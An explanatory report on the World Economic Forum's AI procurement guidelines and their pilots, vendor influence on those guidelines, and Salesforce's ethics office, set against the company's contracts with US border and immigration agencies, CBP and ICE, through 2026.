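The officer who examines the flagged claims is the weakest safeguard. Zick and colleagues cite research showing that people rely too much on a computer's recommendation, sometimes just to save effort. The department would therefore also need to track how often its officers reject a flag, because if they almost never do, the system is making the decisions.

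### The pilots

The UK government was the first to test the guidelines, and the Forum hoped for six months of trials around the world, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* (2019). Teams in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and the Food Standards Agency used them. NHSX, then the health service's technology arm, also used them, according to Verdict.

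The main finding in the World Economic Forum's account of the trials is that principles helped introduce the subject, but officials needed practical tools to apply them in their own country. This useful finding led to the workbook. A trial changed the draft, which is how the centre's method is meant to work, but that doesn't show that either British body bought a better system than it otherwise would have.

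The Food Standards Agency later described an AI project of its own, which may or may not be the one in the Forum's pilot. The agency and its supplier, Cognizant, built a tool to predict which restaurants and food shops were most likely to break hygiene rules, so that councils could inspect them first. The agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses* lists three risk assessments, tests for bias and a human check on every prediction. The agency never put the tool into use, citing "multiple reasons and competing priorities". It credits the Alan Turing Institute's ethics guide for its approach and does not mention the Forum.

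The trials elsewhere achieved less than the announcements suggested. Bahrain joined in 2019, when Murat Sönmez, the head of the centre, spoke of "the world's first AI procurement policy" (Data Centre Solutions' *UK and Bahrain pilot AI procurement guidelines across government*). By June 2020 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had each held workshops for government leaders. The Forum's 2022 paper lists both countries and India as pilots, but describes no purchase in any of the three. The June 2020 toolkit still listed Colombia as a planned pilot, but the 2022 paper does not include it, so that trial probably never took place.

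The affiliated centre in Brazil ran the two best-documented pilots, both in 2021. The São Paulo metro wanted cameras and sensors on its trains to predict faults in the track. It used a form of contract meant for technology that does not yet exist, appointed an independent board of specialists, and carried out Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment. The Hospital das Clínicas, the country's largest hospital complex, worked on connecting more than 60 computer systems and created new departments to manage its data. The metro tested four of the guidelines and the hospital three others, but neither was assigned the ninth, which covers what happens after the sale.

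### The British guidance in 2026

The Office for AI published its own version, the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), on 8 June 2020. The guidelines were never binding, but the government still recommends them, at least formally. They were on its website in May 2026, and the UK Government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement*, a policy note for public buyers, refers to them as existing guidance.

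The guidelines are now out of date in places, though. The text is still dated 2020, and it refers readers to the Office for AI, which no longer exists as a separate body, and to procurement regulations that a new act replaced in February 2025. That same month the government launched a broader guide, the AI Playbook. The Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) presents it as technical guidance on using AI safely and effectively. The playbook covers buying AI in its section on building AI solutions, according to Bird & Bird's *An “AI Playbook for the UK Government” has been released*. The Government Commercial Agency, the state's central purchasing body, offers a third guide, *Buyer’s guidance*. An official starting a purchase today has little reason to begin with the 2020 text, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

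No study appears to have measured whether the guidelines changed what governments bought or how well those purchases worked. In 2022 the Forum proposed indicators for future pilots. Most count activity, such as workshops, press reports and audits per year, and none would record whether the resulting system treated people correctly.

Research by Zick and colleagues comes closest to an independent evaluation. They interviewed officials who had seen this toolkit or Canada's directive in use in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, and asked a Harvard computer science group to find ways to follow the Forum's text while defeating its purpose. The group mostly succeeded by reading requirements narrowly. For example, a vendor could say its model was too complex to explain, and an official without AI expertise might accept this even if a simpler model would be just as accurate.

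Some purchases described in the interviews also avoided the checks altogether. One city tested AI cameras in a historically over-policed neighbourhood under a contract too small to trigger the full process. Elsewhere, an agency bought software for managing welfare cases and did not foresee that AI would decide the order in which staff dealt with them. In Brazil, a government lawyer said in-house development was a serious obstacle to using the Forum's checklist.

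These interviews and the desk exercise cannot show how often such failures happen, but later work suggests that the shortage of expertise has persisted. Procurement Magazine's *An 'Expensive Failure'* reports that the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit, spoke to more than 50 public practitioners and found agencies buying AI tools without being able to challenge vendors' claims.

### Sellers writing rules for buyers

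Salesforce, Deloitte and Splunk sell to governments, and their staff helped write advice for their own customers. In 2025, for example, the Food Standards Agency took bids through a purchasing system at a force.com address, a domain Salesforce owns. The toolkit lists the employers of its authors and contributors, so readers can see the conflict of interest, but there is no account of how the drafters dealt with it.

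Some of the advice favours sellers. A company that talks to officials before they invite bids can steer them towards a problem its product solves. The World Economic Forum also suggests letting vendors comment on the criteria for judging bids. An open problem statement leaves the choice of technology to the seller and makes competing offers harder to compare. Under the guidelines, bidders should describe earlier ethical projects "complete with client references", a requirement that Sanchez-Graells wanted to remove because it favours established companies over new ones. The examples also favour sellers. Three boxes present Google Cloud's products or practices as models and a diagram shows Deloitte's own framework for managing data, but no Salesforce product appears.

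Other passages would cost the same companies money. The Forum recommends open standards and royalty-free licences, and wants buyers to own the data a system produces and to be able to maintain the system without the vendor. The workbook is even less convenient for Salesforce, which mainly sells ready-made software that runs on its own servers. The workbook sorts purchases into nine combinations of where the data may be stored and how much the buyer must know about the processing. Ready-made online software fits only the combination in which all the data can leave the agency and nobody needs to know how the system handles it, so it would not suit the welfare department above.

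The British version offers a rough check on the companies' influence, since civil servants adapted it from the same draft for their own use. It keeps early contact with suppliers and open problem statements, so governments evidently wanted these too. They had a reason to, because officials who specify a product in advance tend to specify one they already know. But the UK Government is stricter on three points. It rules out giving any supplier an advantage through early talks, asks bidders for examples of their ethical practice without requiring client references, and names lock-in in one of its ten headings, whereas the Forum puts it last under its tenth guideline. The comparison is imperfect because industry also commented on the British text and the Office for AI worked on both.

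On this evidence, the companies did not capture the guidelines. Their influence shows in smaller things, such as the client references, the vendors' comments on criteria and the choice of examples. The protections against lock-in are real but mostly optional, since buyers need only "consider" them, and Sanchez-Graells thought they were complicated to put into practice. To insist on a royalty-free licence, an official has to know what the software is worth and whether another company could run it. Agencies that lack this knowledge often get it from vendors, and the early contact the Forum recommends makes that more likely.

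## The Responsible Use of Technology project and Salesforce's part in it

Salesforce announced in a press release on 6 March 2018 that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) would use its products to recruit agents, manage "border activities" and deal with citizens online. Within four months, Salesforce employees were protesting against the sale. Their protest led to an ethics office at the company, which helped to start the centre's Responsible Use of Technology project on ethics inside technology companies.

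### The employees' letter

In June 2018, while US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, more than 650 of Salesforce's roughly 30,000 employees signed a letter to Benioff. They wrote that "our core value of Equality is at stake" and asked the company to re-examine its contract with CBP and speak out against the agency's practices. *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* (Meyer, 2018) compared the letter to similar protests at Microsoft and Amazon.

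Benioff refused to reconsider the contract. Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is 'Proud' of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018) reports that in a memo of 27 June he called the separations immoral and said he had given money to legal groups helping the families, but argued that Salesforce's software played no part in the policy. The company pledged $1 million to help separated families. Bach's *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000 Donation* (2018) reports that RAICES, a Texas group, rejected that sum from Salesforce. Although Benioff may well have been right that no Salesforce product separated a family, the software was still relevant because an agency that recruits faster can carry out more of its policy.

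In July he announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology. He said he preferred a central office that could anticipate controversies to playing "ethics whack-a-mole" by dealing with each one as it came up. Emily Witt, who co-wrote the letter, later recalled that they had also asked Salesforce to set policies on how customers may use its products and to change how it designs them. The office met much of that request, while the contract stayed in force. HSToday quotes Benioff as telling the news site Recode that "we didn't have a way to have the conversation, and now we do".

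Thirty-two Salesforce customers, not satisfied with a conversation, signed an open letter about the contract in July, according to CIO's *Marc Benioff calls for "ethical and humane use of technology"*. Tony Prophet, the company's chief equality officer, ran the new office until December, when Salesforce hired Paula Goldman from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, as its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer.

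### The meeting and the project

In November 2018, Salesforce and the Forum brought more than 40 people from companies, governments, universities and non-profits to the centre in the Presidio. By Salesforce's account, they worked in three groups for four hours. The project grew out of this meeting. Its early participants included Microsoft, Deloitte, the software company Workday, the UN's human rights office, the Omidyar Network and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in California.

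Salesforce paid two full-time employees to lead the project as secondees. They were to recruit and look after the participating organisations and help "shape the strategic direction and deliverables". One of them, Daniel Lim, took over as lead in the second year. Goldman sat on the steering committee. Salesforce therefore had far more influence over this project than over the procurement guidelines.

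The participants thought that many companies had already written ethical principles but did not know how to apply them in daily work. They set up three workstreams:

- **Training.** The main product was an online course on the responsible use of AI, which teaches people to spot bias in data and algorithms. It runs on Salesforce's Trailhead site, and more than 21,000 people had taken it by the time Salesforce described the project.
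- **Organisation.** The Forum and the Markkula Center wrote *Ethics by Design*, a paper on how a company can change its structure and culture so that staff behave more ethically. It draws on behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make decisions. The project also surveyed 99 Forum members and partners about the ethical culture of their organisations, and published case studies of Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce.
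- **Product design.** This group dealt with ways to build ethical checks into the development of a product, mostly through workshops in which companies presented their own methods. Microsoft hosted one.

Salesforce's contribution on product design was about Vaccine Cloud, software that helped health agencies distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Booking only online and only in English would shut out people who had no smartphone or didn't speak English. The company presented its risk assessment and the principles it had written for such products to the other participants. This is a good use of a multistakeholder project, because another company could apply the lesson at once. The number of people who took the course on bias is much weaker evidence of the project's value, because finishing it doesn't show that anyone later built a fairer system.

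### How the ethics office works

The Forum published the Salesforce study on 8 September 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022) remains the fullest public description of the office. A few members of staff and outside consultants first drew up a list of possible principles from UN human rights agreements. Salesforce then asked all 30,000 employees to rank them, and five came out on top:

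| Principle | What Salesforce aims to do |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Ensure that the direct use of its technology upholds equal protections |
| Privacy | Help customers protect people's data |
| Safety | Protect people from direct harm by its technology |
| Honesty | Oppose knowing use of its technology to spread disinformation |
| Inclusion | Widen access to technology |

An employee who has a concern about a product's use can raise it by email, in a chat channel or through a confidential portal. The office judges how urgent it is and whether a policy already covers it. If none does, staff investigate five questions:

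1. How directly does the use of Salesforce's technology lead to the harm?
2. How badly does it conflict with the company's values and principles?
3. How much would the proposed action reduce the harm?
4. What legal and political issues does it raise around the world?
5. What are other leading technology companies doing about it?

The office takes its recommendation to a subcommittee of the Ethical Use Advisory Council, which usually meets several times before it agrees. The council consists of executives, front-line employees and outside experts, including human rights advocates and AI researchers. Salesforce pays the outside experts and the front-line employees for their time. Goldman was one of the first outside advisers before the company hired her. The council only advises, and in 2022 the co-chief executives, Benioff and Bret Taylor, made the final decision.

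At least one rule produced by the process limits Salesforce's own sales by barring customers from using its software to sell assault weapons online to individuals. But the process would have been little help to the people who wrote the 2018 letter, because they objected to one customer, and the office makes policy for products and, according to the World Economic Forum, not "on a customer-by-customer basis". When employees asked Salesforce to drop the National Rifle Association, Benioff and Taylor answered that the company would not bar specific customers, according to a report by the news site Protocol quoted in *Salesforce to employees*. The policy is defensible, since a software company that picks customers by reputation will treat similar ones differently. But it does not address cases where the harm comes from what the customer does and the software only makes the customer more efficient.

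The question about directness resembles the distinction Benioff drew in his memo between supplying CBP and taking part in its policy. The company's responsibility under the human rights and safety principles is also clearest when its technology directly causes the harm. An investigation of the border contract could have concluded, as Benioff did before the office existed, that recruitment software was too remote from the separations to justify any action.

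### Salesforce as subject and author

Benioff chaired the centre, and his company, Salesforce, paid the project's leaders. The project then published a study of Salesforce. Two of the study's four lead authors, Christina Zhang and Rayce Smallwood, worked in the Salesforce office it describes. The study also quotes Zhang, who recalls the office's early days as "an amazing period of intense – and intentional – growth". It discloses the authors' employers and Salesforce's funding of the secondees, so readers can see most of the conflict of interest. But it identifies Benioff only as Salesforce's chairman and co-chief executive, and does not mention that he was a trustee of the organisation that published it.

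There are good answers to this criticism. Brian Green, a university ethicist at the Markkula Center, was another lead author, and Emily Ratté of the Forum was the fourth. Salesforce's competitors took part in the project and could have objected to a flattering account. The study also names the dispute that led to the office, quotes the employees' letter and describes the origin of each company's ethics programme as "a stumble". That makes it franker than Salesforce's own article about the project, which does not mention the letter.

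These answers rebut a charge of concealment better than they prove independence. Green had attended the first meeting in 2018, and the Markkula Center was a partner in the project's publications, so he was an outsider to Salesforce but not to the project. The two earlier studies were about Microsoft and IBM, so those companies had little reason to demand harsher treatment of the next one. Steven Mills of Boston Consulting Group praised the group because he had "never heard anything outside the forum repeated". This discretion makes it easier for companies to admit mistakes to each other, but it also means the public learns only of the mistakes they agree to publish.

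The study was intended to help other companies learn from Salesforce's experience, not to audit Salesforce, and for that purpose it makes sense for insiders to explain how the office works. *3 Lessons in Tech Ethics From a Tech Giant* (Green, Ratté and colleagues, 2022) went further by recommending "a responsible innovation process you can trust". Supporting that recommendation requires evidence that the process changes decisions, and the study contains little of it.

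Most of the study's figures measure reach among employees. Over two years, 4,900 new employees attended the ethics session in their induction course, more than 14,000 staff received the newsletter, and over 1,300 belonged to the chat channel. The clearest change in the products is the replacement of thousands of terms such as "master" in code and documentation. The study does not count the concerns employees raised, the council's recommendations or the recommendations the chief executives rejected. It includes examples of team goals, such as publishing a model card (a summary of how an AI model works and where it may fail) before a model's general release, but does not give the number of teams that met them. It describes the border contract as "ongoing" and does not explain whether the new office ever reviewed it.

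A survey of 2,400 American consumers, commissioned by Salesforce, found that 93% thought companies had a responsibility to look beyond profit. This gave the company a commercial reason to have an ethics office, but it is not evidence of how well the office works.

### The project, the office and the border contract since 2022

The project's later history is unclear. Lim had hoped to build a "maturity model", a scale on which companies could measure their progress, and to extend the work to responsible investment. The Forum invited other companies to follow Salesforce in telling their stories. Its later AI Governance Alliance may have absorbed the project or replaced it.

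Salesforce still has its ethics office, which it says guides how the company designs, develops and deploys new technology. The office now has principles for AI agents. Agents make its task harder because one that acts on its own brings Salesforce's technology closer to the final decision than a database does, which makes it harder for the company to describe its part as indirect.

CBP has kept using Salesforce too. AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against such contracts, calculated that the agency spent $100.7 million on Salesforce products and services between 2018 and June 2021, though part of the money went to contractors who worked with the software. According to the contracts database HigherGov, CBP ordered up to $6.5 million of support for its Salesforce systems from one of these contractors, Steampunk, in August 2024, and the order could run until 29 September 2026. In a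 purchasing forecast listed on HigherGov, *Enterprise Cloud Customer Relationship Management Platform (ECCRMP)*, CBP calls Salesforce "instrumental" and describes a growing backlog of requests for new applications. The agency would now find the software much harder to give up than in 2018, when it had just bought it.

### The offer to ICE

In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Salesforce had offered its AI to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States. A five-page memo of 26 August explained how the company could help ICE nearly triple its workforce by hiring 10,000 officers and agents "expeditiously". The Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* reported that other documents listed possible contracts and outlined how AI could analyse reports to the agency's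 tip line. It described the offer as Benioff's own, but the memo it cited was the company's. KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE* reported that Salesforce did not dispute the documents' authenticity and had worked with ICE under earlier administrations. The documents do not show that ICE bought what Salesforce offered.

The two proposals would fare differently under the office's five questions. Recruiting officers is close to what Salesforce already did for CBP, and the company could call any harm indirect. But if an AI system sorts tips about named people, its output can influence whom officers investigate, and a mistake could lead them to the wrong person. The human rights principle covers this kind of direct use. It isn't publicly known whether the ethics office or its council reviewed either proposal before Salesforce made it.

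In February 2026, Benioff joked at a company event in Las Vegas that ICE agents were in the building watching staff who had come from abroad. Employees reacted angrily on the company's internal chat, according to 404 Media's *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees*. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reported that more than 1,400 employees then signed a letter asking him to cancel all potential business with ICE. That was over twice as many as had signed in 2018. HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff's insensitive ICE comment* (2026) quotes them as "deeply troubled" by the reported offers. They also warned that ICE's use of Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, to handle tips could break the company's policies on ethical use, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives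 leave*.

Because of the office, the 2026 signatories could cite specific policies, an improvement on 2018, when signatories could appeal only to the company's general values. But they still had to write an open letter to the chief executive, although Benioff had created the office to give staff a regular way to raise such questions. Some may have used the internal channels first, and a confidential complaint would leave no public trace.

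On 25 August 2026, followers of the Buddhist monk Thích Nhất Hạnh, whom Benioff has described as a strong influence, brought a letter to Salesforce's San Francisco headquarters asking the company to end its contracts with ICE. More than 630 people and congregations had signed it, according to Madrid-Lilly's *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action* (2026). About 100 people protested outside Dreamforce on 15 September, some of them over the ICE contracts. Gazetteer SF reported in *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff 'support democracy'* (2026) that it was still unclear whether Salesforce had given up its potential business with ICE.
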